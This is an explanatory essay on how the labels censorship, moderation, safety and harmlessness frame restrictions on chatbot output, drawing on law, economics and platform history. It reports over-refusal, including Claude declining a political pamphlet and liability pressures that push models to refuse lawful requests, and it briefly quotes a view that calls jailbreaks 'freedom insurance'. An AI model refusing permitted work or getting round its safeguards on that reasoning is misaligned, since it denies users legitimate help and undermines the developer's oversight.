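# How the words censorship, moderation, safety and harmlessness shape debates about AI alignment

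## What is being named, and how a name could matter

The companies that build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude restrict what those models will say. A chatbot may decline to give instructions for making a bomb, attach a warning to an answer about a controversial book, or only partly answer a question about a politician. Different people may call the same restriction censorship, content moderation, safety or harmlessness.

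The choice of words has become part of the debate about AI alignment. Alignment means making an AI system act on intended goals and values, though many people use the term more loosely for any training that shapes a model's answers. Two people can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about what to call it.

"Output control" is a neutral term for any measure that limits or steers the text a language model produces. The most visible result of an output control is a refusal, a response that declines all or part of a request. Much of the quarrel over names is about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected believe that whoever set the restriction had the right to set it.

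### Where output controls act

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and a developer can remove documents from that collection beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers remove documents containing knowledge related to biological threats. They flag these documents in several stages, using fixed rules and trained classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, mention a cruder filter that counts "dirty words" to find and drop adult websites.

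Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and which requests it declines. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In another, the developer writes a set of principles that replaces the human comparisons.

Once the model is in use, the company usually places its own instructions on the model's role, priorities and limits before each conversation. Users do not normally see these instructions, which are called the system prompt. According to its *System prompts*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes one version of the core prompt for current models but not others, including those for chats with web search turned on.

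Classifiers can also check the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both, and block what they flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a list of rules in ordinary language on permitted and restricted content, which the researchers use to produce labelled examples for training the classifier. The permitted categories are meant to limit over-refusal, the usual word for declining a request that the person using the word thinks is harmless. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic can respond to a flag by adding instructions to the system prompt in the middle of a chat, and that it stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Users can sometimes see the check happen. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large show an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

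Usage policies are rules for people. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a user who appears to break the rules may get a warning, slower service or a closed account. Anthropic adds that running into a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly separates rules for users from guidance for models. The Model Spec publicly describes how OpenAI's models should behave, with hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change. Separate usage policies cover what people may do with the products.

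These measures differ in cost, depth and visibility. Removing a subject from the training data means retraining the model from scratch, which few organisations can afford, but the resulting model lacks the knowledge. Changing a system prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but it leaves the knowledge in the model. A refusal shows the user that something is missing, whereas a gap in the training data may leave no trace in the answer.

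Ball and Hackemann stress that the same methods can serve different purposes, since the procedure that keeps a model from giving out bomb-making instructions can also keep it from mentioning a historical event. In their account, every form of alignment suppresses or alters output in some way. The differences in meaning between censorship, moderation, safety and harmlessness therefore have to come from who imposes the restriction and why, rather than from the mechanism.

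### The four words

Ball and Hackemann use the Cambridge Dictionary definition of censorship, in which an authority restricts which ideas people may voice and keeps communications from the public because of the ideas in them. Calling something censorship therefore implies that someone with power acted out of hostility to an idea. It also places a heavy burden of justification on that actor, because most people who use the word already disapprove. People dispute whether a private company can be an authority in this sense.

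Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules on what people may post on a service or what the service may produce. The actor here is a company managing its own service, and its reason for acting is that the service has rules. The company has to show that its rules are reasonable and that it applies them evenly, which is easier than defending the suppression of an idea. The term can cover more than refusals. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) also applies it to warnings and to conditional phrasing that leaves the judgement to the user.

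Anthropic's policy shows how close "censorship" and "moderation" can be in meaning. The company forbids customers to use Claude to find content "to censor on behalf of a government organization", but it exempts content moderation unless the moderation serves a forbidden purpose. Both activities might involve the same software and the same posts, and the policy distinguishes them by whether a government wants the posts removed. It uses a third term, "safeguards", for the blocks that Anthropic places on Claude itself.

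Safety means protection from harm, and the word draws attention to the hazard and away from whoever does the protecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups data curation, training, content filters and user monitoring together as "technical safeguards". Even this plain label presupposes a danger to guard against. Once people accept that something is a safety measure, the burden of justification tends to fall on whoever wants it removed. The word's scope also varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses "safety training" for both the post-training that teaches the model its principles and the earlier removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text. Danger to life, breach of privacy and breach of decency are rather different reasons for leaving something out.

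Harmlessness is a goal that developers train AI assistants toward, along with helpfulness and honesty. It means the assistant should neither cause harm nor help others cause it. Unlike the other three words, it names a trait of the assistant, as "kind" does for a person, so a refusal looks like good character and hardly like a restriction. The word doesn't show that somebody had to decide what counts as harm. Depending on the training method, that was either the people who compared answers or the people who wrote the principles.

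### One refusal, four descriptions

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story from July 2026, reports that Claude declined to make a pamphlet critical of Thailand's king. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, made the request while testing chatbots as a user in Australia would. Thailand restricts and punishes such criticism by law. The board could not determine why the models it tested responded as they did, but it suggested that they might have absorbed biases from their training data and that companies might have weighed risks and liabilities.

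Each of the four words yields a natural description of this refusal, and each description rests on something that it leaves unstated.

| Word | The refusal in that vocabulary | What the description takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Criticism of a king was kept from the public. | Some authority wanted the criticism suppressed, and its political content was the reason. |
| Content moderation | Anthropic enforced its rules on a request. | A rule covers the pamphlet, and the company may set such rules for its own service. |
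| Safety | A safeguard stopped a request that could put people at risk. | The pamphlet endangers somebody, and refusing to write it lowers the danger. |
| Harmlessness | The assistant declined to take part in something hurtful. | Offence to a king, or trouble for his critics, is a harm that outweighs the user's purpose. |

The known facts do not fully support any of these. If the refusal came from skewed training data, perhaps nobody at Anthropic decided on it, although "censorship" implies that someone did. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) avoids this problem by referring to possible "free speech infringements by proxy", and MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports the phrase "censorship by proxy". On that reading, the authority is a restrictive state, and the model passes on the state's restriction with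 or without the company's knowledge. The commentator Clay Calvert, in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), calls what the board found censorship, without adding "by proxy".

"Content moderation" has the opposite weakness, because it suggests a company enforcing its rules, and here the company has no obvious rule to enforce. Anthropic's current policy does not ban criticism of monarchs. It forbids users from humiliating or harassing individuals and from breaking the law of their own jurisdiction, but a pamphlet criticising a monarch need not humiliate anyone, and a user in Brisbane does not live under Thai law.

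Calling a refusal "safety" requires identifying someone in danger. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives instructions for self-harm and advice that helps somebody carry out a violent act as examples of how an assistant might cause harm just by following instructions. A political pamphlet is very different from both, but a person who handed it out in Bangkok could be arrested, and someone thinking of that person might in good faith call the refusal a precaution.

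"Harmlessness" best fits the possibility that nobody decided anything about kings. Training a model to avoid harm in general could have produced this refusal as a side effect. But the word fits easily because it is so broad that it would also describe a refusal to criticise any public figure, provided that somebody might take offence.

Researchers who want to count such refusals also have to choose a word for them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) classes explicit refusals as "hard censorship" and gives the error message "Blocked for safety reasons" as an example of a refusal, so the researchers count as censorship an event that the operator attributes to safety. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) instead defines a refusal as any case of declining, whatever the motive, and reserves "censorship" for refusals tied to the suppression of politically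 sensitive content. That definition would probably cover the Thai pamphlet, but on the basis of its topic, because the Oversight Board could not establish the motive.

### Four claims about what a word does

The choice of word may not matter much, because people may judge the restriction itself, whatever it is called. Whether they do is an empirical question. Of four claims about the word, three imply that it has some effect of its own, and the fourth implies that it has none.

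The simplest claim is that people judge the same restriction differently depending on what it is called, which psychologists call a framing effect. To test this, a researcher would show everyone the same refusal, assign the label at random, and ask how fair the refusal was and whether the company had the right to make it. Different ratings across labels would support the claim, and similar ratings in a large sample would count against it. But a label can also carry information. A reader who sees "censorship" may infer that a government was involved, and so judge a different event from the one a reader who sees "safety" has in mind. A good experiment would therefore state who set the restriction and why, then check whether the label still affects the ratings.

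Second, a word may change what people group together. If "safety" covers both bioweapons and sexual content, people may use an argument for restricting the first to justify restricting the second. Similarly, people who count politically motivated refusals as "censorship" may include refusals with other causes. The evidence for this effect is in definitions, company policy categories and researchers' coding rules. It is strongest when something moves into or out of a category while the control on it stays the same. A broad category alone is weak evidence, because the people who use it may still distinguish between its members. The evidence should also show them applying an argument, statistic or rule that made sense for one member to the rest.

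The third claim is that when a company, research field or government office changes the word it uses, it also changes what it works on. OpenAI, at least, thinks vocabulary has practical uses. It says its Model Spec gives staff in research, policy, legal and other departments "a shared vocabulary" for discussing how models behave. This is the company's account of its own document, so it shows intention more than effect. Better evidence would come from comparing an institution's budgets, hiring, mandates and tests before and after a change of name, ideally alongside a similar institution that kept the old one. Even then, the timing can mislead, because new leaders often introduce a new name and new priorities together, and the priorities might have changed just as much under the old name.

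A rival to all of these claims is that people's choice of words merely reflects loyalties and interests they already have. People call a restriction censorship when it falls on their own side and moderation when it falls on the other, and companies pick the word that harms them least. If so, the same speaker will switch words when the target changes, political allegiance will predict a person's choice of word better than any feature of the restriction, and institutions will change their work before their vocabulary. Anthropic's use of "censor" for governments and "safeguards" for itself would fit this prediction, but it would fit equally well with a sincere belief that state coercion differs from a company's limits on its own product. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what Anthropic calls a similar restriction when a competitor imposes it.

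The rival claim is compatible with the others. A politician may choose "censorship" purely out of party interest, because the word influences listeners. Loyalty would then explain who uses the word, and framing would explain its effect on listeners. The two are hard to separate in records of public debate, where speakers choose their own words, but an experiment can separate them by assigning the words at random.

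## Whether restricting a model's output is censorship

At least three definitions of censorship are in use. They differ over who can censor and whether the censor's reasons matter.

### Who can censor, and what counts

The narrowest definition of censorship covers only acts by governments. Moses (2024) defends this definition in *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning*, drawing on experience moderating content for social media platforms. People who work in trust and safety, the part of a company that writes and enforces rules against abuse, tend to respond to accusations of censorship by saying that only a government can censor. Moses quotes the remark "Mark Zuckerberg does not own any prisons" from one of them, Dave Willner, formerly of Facebook and OpenAI.

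Moses has in mind governments that silence political views, but if all that matters is who acts, the definition also covers laws that have little to do with politics, such as Minnesota's law against AI "nudification" tools, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. Mike Masnick reports on the technology site Techdirt that Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law as unconstitutional. If xAI had dropped the feature voluntarily, that would not be censorship under this definition, and neither would a company quietly telling its chatbot never to mention a rival.

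The dictionary definition that Ball and Hackemann use refers to "an authority" and does not mention governments, so a church, an employer or a school board can censor, and perhaps a company with enough users can too. The definition also requires the authority to object to the ideas in the communication, which excludes spam filters. It may also exclude filters against bomb-making recipes, since a recipe expresses little or no opinion.

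The broadest definition, from Wang and Göksel's *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, drops that condition. They define censorship as "any intentional suppression of certain content from an information system", whether by a state or a corporation. This includes spam filters, copyright filters and filters for bomb-making instructions. It excludes a model that avoids a subject only because its training data contained little about it, since nobody suppressed anything on purpose. Wang and Göksel do not quite keep to this definition, since they later ask how common "unintended censorship" is.

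Legislators have also written broad definitions of censorship into law. In 2021 Texas forbade large social media platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar statute. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Texas definition covers blocking a post, removing it, cutting off its advertising income or making it less visible, and the Florida definition covers even attaching a label. Goldman (2024), in the Cato Institute's review of the Court's term, calls the two statutes "censorship laws", so each side of the dispute has applied the word to the other.

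*Moderation Is Different From Censorship*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defines censorship as a third party stopping a message that the sender wants to send and the receiver wants to receive. A platform is moderating if it only spares users what they would rather not see, and it could prove this by offering a setting that shows banned posts to anyone who wants them. This test is hard to apply to a chatbot because the company that blocks the answer would also have been its sender. It is easier to apply when a government forbids an answer that the company wants to give.

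### The argument that all alignment is censorship

Wang and Göksel published their essay in Reboot, a newsletter on technology and politics, early in Donald Trump's second term. Wang researches digital surveillance and online censorship, and Göksel is an engineer who works on language models. They think that in discussions of alignment, researchers worry about models becoming too powerful, or about users doing so, for instance by learning to build biological weapons, but few worry about the companies that build the models or the governments that can pressure those companies. They attribute this to industry, government and wealthy technologists funding much of AI research.

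They then define censorship and concede, despite the essay's title, that "censorship isn't always inherently objectionable". They then argue from how language models work. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and alignment techniques make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Companies use these techniques deliberately to control what the model produces, which is censorship under this definition.

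Wang and Göksel find examples of censorship at every stage, from the choice of training data to the instructions in a finished product. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general requests about voting procedures, including registration and polling places, although this information was lawful and public. OpenAI may have feared that the model would send voters to the wrong place, but Wang and Göksel's definition doesn't depend on the reason.

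Wang and Göksel predict that censorship of language models will be worse than censorship on social media. In the United States, a law called Section 230 makes it hard to hold platforms liable for what their users post. Model developers argue that they produce content rather than host it, which helps them against copyright claims but may leave them liable for what their models write. This possible liability gives them a reason to make their models refuse too much. Wang and Göksel observe that people could share lock-picking diagrams on Instagram while ChatGPT refused to help with the same subject. They add that few companies can afford to train a leading model, and that outsiders can hardly check what a company left out because they would have to retrain the model. Models trained on text from older models also inherit those models' restrictions.

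This argument depends mostly on its definition of censorship, and even that definition doesn't support the claim that *all* alignment is censorship. As Wang and Göksel themselves note, post-training also makes a model sound human, and it does so by shifting the same probabilities. Nobody would ordinarily say that a model trained to write in full sentences suppresses sentence fragments. The mechanism shows that alignment steers output, but not that it suppresses particular content.

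Another difficulty is that the essay's examples involve state restrictions, while its broad definition of censorship also covers filters against bomb-making. The essay opens with a chatbot that refuses to help someone who urgently needs an abortion, and it cites the refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek on political subjects. Readers are likely to object to these cases because a state is behind the refusals, which makes them censorship in the narrow sense. When the filters are called censorship too, some of that objection transfers to them. Wang and Göksel might reply that they intend this, because they think "alignment" is an uncritically positive word that hides who holds power. They want transparency reports, appeals against restrictions, and money for research on measuring and evading censorship. But a company could owe its users an appeal whatever it calls the restriction, and large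 platforms already hear appeals against what they call moderation.

### Tools that serve any purpose

Ball and Hackemann start from the same fact about mechanisms but argue for a more limited conclusion, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Their paper won an award at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a notice from LMU, the Munich university where they work. They call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" because the idea of alignment doesn't specify whose goals and values a model should act on. A method that trains a model to refuse a list of prompts works equally well when a censor writes the list, and China's regulator reportedly requires companies to use such lists.

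They also separate censorship, which puts information out of reach, from manipulation, which distorts an answer that the user still receives. The debate over which word to use mostly concerns refusals, which people can see. People may never apply any of the four words to a slanted answer, because the user does not notice the slant.

Ball and Hackemann compare what it takes to misuse each of three stages of control:

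| | Filtering training data | Post-training | Control during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pipeline that prepares and trains the model | The model's weights (its learned parameters) | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
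| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

By this comparison, almost anyone who runs a chatbot could censor it superficially, but only a large developer, or a state able to compel one, could do so thoroughly. A state can also influence foreign models by controlling what its citizens publish. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models withheld information when users wrote in simplified Chinese, and they call this "self-censorship" even though the developers may not have intended it.

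Because they hold that every form of alignment suppresses or alters something, they need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors while harming billions of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. They offer these conditions as a strict minimum and accept that societies disagree about harder cases, such as where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins.

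The human-rights condition clearly applies to a government that hides a massacre. It is harder to apply to a law on hate speech, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights permits limits that protect other people's rights and public order. An outsider can partly check the condition about private interests by finding out whether users could learn of the restriction and whether they had any recourse. But every company restricts its product partly out of self-interest, if only to avoid lawsuits, so a determined critic could apply this condition to almost any unpublished rule.

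Some libertarians would stop alignment research altogether. They argue that adults can decide for themselves what to read and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for radical pamphlets. On this view, jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as VPNs help people get past a national firewall. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have already played a part in suicides, that criminals could use unrestricted models, and that mistakes will do more harm as AI systems act with less supervision.

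Other critics think the warning is exaggerated. They argue that a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, and that courts and legislation guard against abuse in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that this protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce it, and that American free-speech law might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model. They leave the point about bans largely unanswered. One possible reply is that citizens notice when a government bans a chatbot but may not notice when a permitted one has been trained to avoid a subject.

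### The same mathematics for platforms, states and chatbots

Kominers and Shapiro formally model the shared mechanism in *Robust Content Moderation* (2024). Both are economists, and Kominers is also a research partner at a16z crypto, which invests in social media platforms and reviewed a draft of the paper for compliance.

The model has three parties: a sender, a moderator and a receiver. The sender sends a signal and may or may not know θ, a fact about the world such as the correct way to build a bomb. The moderator, who may also know θ, sees the signal and can pass it on, block it, attach a warning or secretly rewrite it. The receiver sees only the resulting message and then acts. The moderator doesn't control what the sender tries to send or what the receiver does.

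Kominers and Shapiro ask when a moderator can change the outcome *robustly*, meaning that the receiver cannot restore the original outcome by reading messages differently. Their main result is that a moderator can do this only by removing information about θ. A policy removes information if nobody could use the moderated message alone to recover what the unmoderated message revealed about θ.

In this proof, σ is the sender's rule, μ₀ is the default policy of passing signals on, μ is the moderator's policy, and α is the receiver's rule for turning messages into actions. Rules joined by ∘ apply from right to left. If μ removes no information, some decoding rule Γ satisfies Γ∘μ∘σ = μ₀∘σ. The receiver can decode first and then act as before, so α∘Γ∘μ∘σ = α∘μ₀∘σ, which is the outcome without moderation.

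As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely recipes and only one makes a working bomb. That recipe also makes a useful fertiliser, and the sender posts it. To the moderator, a bomb is worth -100, the fertiliser 10, and anything else 0. The receiver may want either product and knows the moderator's policy.

| Moderator's policy | Receiver's best chance of making the product | Range of the moderator's expected payoff |
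|---|---|---|
| Pass the post on | 1 | −100 to +10 |
| Attach a warning | 1 | −100 to +10 |
| Block the post only if recipe 7 is the right one | 1 | −100 to +10 |
| Erase every recipe | 1 in 1,000 | −0.1 to +0.01 |

The warning fails because the receiver can ignore it. Selective blocking fails because the receiver can infer from a blocked post that recipe 7 is the right one. Only erasing every recipe works, but it prevents the receiver from making fertiliser as well as a bomb. Kominers and Shapiro prove more generally that a moderator can rule out the bad outcomes and keep better ones only if the better ones do not depend on the information that the policy removes.

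The moderator in this model does not know what receivers intend, so the model compares ranges rather than averages. If the moderator knew that a fraction q of receivers were would-be bombers and the rest were making fertiliser, passing the post on would yield −100q + 10(1 − q) on average. Erasing the post would be better when q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent, because that average would then be negative.

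The moderator in this model can also be a state censor, with θ as the time and place of a protest and the loss of 100 as the harm to the regime if a crowd gathers. The regime sees little value in other uses of this information, so it loses almost nothing by erasing it. A censor faces a harder choice with news of business opportunities abroad, which can help people leave but can also help the economy. Kominers and Shapiro cite research by King, Pan and Roberts, who found that Chinese censors were stricter with posts that could coordinate protest than with critical opinions, although studies elsewhere qualify this pattern.

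Robust moderation has to remove a piece of information in every form the sender could give it, which is harder when the sender is a language model because it can readily put text into cipher. A filter that catches correct bomb recipes, for example, would miss one with its steps in reverse order. Moderation is easier in another respect, because a developer can try to keep the recipe out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which no platform can do to a human user. Kominers and Shapiro note that this is difficult in practice and can make the model worse. Even complete erasure fails if the receiver turns to another sender whom the moderator cannot reach.

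The result does not apply to every restriction. A company may object to slurs themselves, regardless of what readers do afterwards. It can keep its model from using them by controlling the wording, without removing any information.

### When only purpose and authority differ

In Kominers and Shapiro's equations, a loss is anything the moderator wants to avoid. A value of −100 could stand for deaths in an explosion or for a dictator's embarrassment, and the moderator could be a ministry or a start-up. We therefore can't tell from the equations whether a restriction is censorship. Someone who points out that a safety filter works like a censor's filter is right about the software but has given no reason to object to the filter. A company also can't justify a filter by showing that it runs on ordinary safety technology.

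Because the mechanism is shared, developers who learn to build a more accurate classifier for weapons recipes also learn how to build one for dissent, so Ball and Hackemann's warning holds whichever word one prefers. A new owner or a new law can also repurpose an existing system without changing its design. Outsiders cannot tell from a refusal alone which purpose it serves. They need other evidence, such as a government order, a published rule or the testimony of employees.

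In the model, a receiver who thinks that a moderator's warnings reflect bias will ignore them. Kominers and Shapiro give this, along with cost, as one reason why outside fact-checking on social media has been short-lived. Erasure works whether or not people trust the moderator. Kominers and Shapiro do not discuss labels such as "censorship", but their result implies that if the word makes people trust a company less, the company's warnings and corrections should lose their effect while its refusals keep theirs, at least where the information is hard to find elsewhere. The accusation could then push the company towards refusals, which resemble censorship more than warnings and corrections do.

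### Moderation as a private party's choice

Many defenders of moderation argue that whether a restriction counts as censorship depends on whether a government imposes it. In their view, a government that suppresses speech limits other people's freedom, whereas a company that declines to carry a message is exercising its own. In the United States this argument rests on the First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting speech and leaves private parties free to choose what they publish.

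The Supreme Court considered the argument when NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged the Texas and Florida laws. One appeals court had found that platforms exercise editorial discretion when they moderate, while another had held that moderation is "not speech". In July 2024 the justices set aside both judgments because neither court had worked out everything the laws covered, and sent the cases back without a final ruling on either law.

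In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Court had earlier ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticised, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a group whose message they rejected. In each case a private party was combining other people's speech into something of its own. Kagan reasoned that a platform does the same when it removes or demotes posts under its published standards. The Court had upheld requirements that a shopping mall allow leaflets and that law schools admit military recruiters, because neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything by hosting them.

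Texas said it wanted to correct a bias against conservatives and called its law a ban on "viewpoint discrimination". Kagan answered that the Court uses this phrase for what governments may not do, while Texas was using it to stop private parties from choosing their own message. The label did not change the legal result in this case because, she wrote, "the innocent-sounding phrase does not redeem the prohibited goal".

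The decision concerns what a state may do to a platform and doesn't settle what people should call the platform's own conduct. A newspaper editor may legally drop a story out of dislike for its politics, but a reader who calls this censorship is using the word much as the dictionary does. Moses grants that censorship is a moral concept as well as a legal one, and that something "feels off" when powerful private companies silence groups they dislike.

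He still wants to keep the words distinct, for three reasons. Censors aim at political uniformity and can imprison people, whereas moderators try to keep a service usable and at worst close an account. Calling moderation censorship also demoralises people who do difficult work in good faith. And users banned from one platform can go to another. The effect on morale has no bearing on whether the word is accurate. His point about alternatives applies least easily to chatbots if Wang and Göksel are right that only a few companies can build the best models.

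### How far the editorial argument reaches a model's answers

Kagan limited her reasoning to feeds that platforms shape with their own content standards. She set aside algorithms that respond only to how users behave, which lower courts have since had to deal with. JOLT Digest, from Harvard's journal of law and technology, argues that TikTok's recommendations belong in this second group and are unprotected. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, describes a decision that protects only a narrow set of company activities as expression. The dispute continues in Florida, where, according to Masnick, the trial judge again described moderation as protected in June 2026 but refused to rule for either side without a trial.

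Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about AI. If employees decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and an algorithm deletes them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects the employees' choice. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model decide what is hateful, because perhaps no human has then chosen to exclude any particular view.

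She was writing about the removal of users' posts, but her distinction fits chatbots surprisingly well. When a developer writes a rule against explaining how to make nerve gas, the model carries out the developer's choice. Training a model to be harmless in general is a much vaguer choice, so if the model then declines to criticise a king, as Claude did in the Oversight Board's test, it is hard to identify an editor who made that decision.

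Unlike a feed, a chatbot also does not collect other people's posts. One could argue that its answers are the company's own speech and deserve more protection than a feed, or that nobody wrote them and they deserve less. An American court faced this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but the judge refused, saying that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* quotes the judge as saying that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

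The company had also relied on its users' rights, arguing, as AEI recounts, that people have a right to receive speech whatever its source. On this argument, a state that blocked a chatbot's output could violate its readers' rights even if the chatbot had no rights and the company itself had said nothing. The judge declined to find at that stage that the output was speech, but did not rule that it wasn't. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the judge took too narrow a view of what counts as speech and was wrong to rely on Barrett's opinion. The parties later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no higher court reviewed the point.

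Courts may end up protecting a model's refusals more strongly than its answers. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August 2026 ruling in which a court in San Jose treated blocking content as protected and recommending it as unprotected. The case was not about chatbots, but if courts took the same approach to them, a company could defend its written refusal rules as editorial choices while remaining liable for its model's answers. This would add to the incentive to refuse, which already worries Wang and Göksel.

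### Four invented cases

The definitions differ most clearly in cases where developers restrict a model in the same way. In each case below, a developer has trained a chatbot to decline questions about one subject.

A government orders every chatbot in the country to decline questions about a dam collapse that officials could have prevented. It forbids companies to mention the order and blocks foreign chatbots. Elsewhere, a company trains its popular chatbot to say nothing about a strike at the company's warehouses. The company keeps this secret, but rival chatbots freely answer questions about the strike.

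In one hypothetical case, a parliament holds a public debate and then bans chatbots from explaining how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Anyone can read the law and challenge it in court, but no lawful chatbot will answer. In another, a small company sells a homework helper for children and states on its front page that it will not discuss drugs. Parents can choose from dozens of other products.

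| Case | State suppression only | An authority suppressing ideas | Any deliberate restriction | Ball and Hackemann's misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam collapse | Censorship | Censorship | Censorship | Misuse, because it denies access to information |
| Warehouse strike | Not censorship | Censorship if the company is an authority | Censorship | Probably misuse, because it serves the company and users cannot see it |
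| Virus law | Censorship | Doubtful, because the target is a method and not an idea | Censorship | Probably not misuse |
| Homework helper | Not censorship | Doubtful, because the aim is to suit the product to children | Censorship | Not misuse |

The state-only definition counts the virus law as censorship, though many people would support that law, and excludes the hidden rule about the strike, which many would resent. Requiring that the state act against dissent, as Moses has in mind, could fix this. But the definition would then depend on motive, and its defender would have to explain why the same motive is acceptable in a company. Under the broad definition all four cases are censorship, so anyone who uses it needs a further argument to condemn the order about the dam and accept the homework helper. The dictionary's definition comes closest to matching what people ordinarily disapprove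 of, but it does not settle whether a company is an authority, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

None of the three definitions mentions whether a company discloses its rules or whether users have alternatives. Their verdicts on censorship would therefore stay the same if the company with the striking workers published its rule, or if every rival also adopted it. But publishing the rule would let users know to look elsewhere, and Ball and Hackemann's complaint about hidden decisions would be much weaker. If every rival adopted the rule, Moses could no longer say that users have somewhere else to go, and in Kominers and Shapiro's terms the receiver would have no other senders.

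## What social media platforms left behind: moderation, trust and safety, and the charge of censorship

Arguments about moderation and censorship online are decades older than chatbots. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) reports that Usenet, a network of discussion groups created in 1979, had no way to moderate a group until 1984. Even after that, readers did most of the filtering themselves, using a "killfile" that listed topics and authors they did not want to see.

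Many Usenet administrators thought that deleting another person's post was censorship, even with no government involved. In the early 1990s a user called Serdar Argic ran software that answered any mention of Turkey or Armenia, even a mention of Thanksgiving turkey, with long denials of the Armenian genocide. It posted about 100 times a day. Administrators could have cancelled every post, but the norm against doing so was too strong. One of them eventually set up a group that cancelled Argic's posts only for people who subscribed to it. This would pass Scott Alexander's later test, because anyone who wanted to read Argic still could.

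The norm weakened when the unwanted posts were advertisements. After a law firm advertised immigration services in 5,500 Usenet groups, some administrators began blocking spammers across the network. Others objected that Usenet's norms forbade blocking even spammers.

Commercial websites wrote their users' rules themselves. Zuckerman, a member of the founding team of Tripod, which gave users free homepages, wrote its terms of service in late 1995. An "abuse" team within the customer service department then removed pages and closed accounts. Tripod's users had no vote on changes to the system, whereas users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world with a few hundred regulars, had approved 44 petitions for such changes by 1996. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci suggest that growth was too fast for a vote, that investors wanted small teams, and that companies feared lawsuits. Facebook and YouTube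 later called their rules "Community Standards" and "Community Guidelines", although the companies wrote them.

### The Good Samaritan of 1996

The fear of lawsuits came from a 1995 New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it filtered and edited what users wrote. A service that removed nothing was therefore safer in court than one that tried to keep its forums civil. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

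The U.S. Code section titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* places its main provisions under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking. The phrase recalls the biblical stranger who helps a wounded traveller, and the laws that protect rescuers from lawsuits over clumsy rescues. The first provision bars treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, "excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", whether or not the Constitution protects that material.

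In Section 230, Congress wrote of blocking, screening and filtering, and the provisions do not use the words "moderation", "safety" or "censorship". The "Good Samaritan" heading presents the blocking of offensive material as a good deed. Platforms can fairly argue that lawmakers expected and encouraged them to remove lawful speech. Their critics can answer that "otherwise objectionable" covers almost anything, and that platforms have a great deal of power if they decide what the phrase covers. In 2020 the Justice Department's *Ramseyer Draft Legislative Reforms to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* proposed that companies should no longer be able to use the first provision to defend a removal. They would have had to rely on the second, which requires good faith.

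### From auction fraud to hate speech

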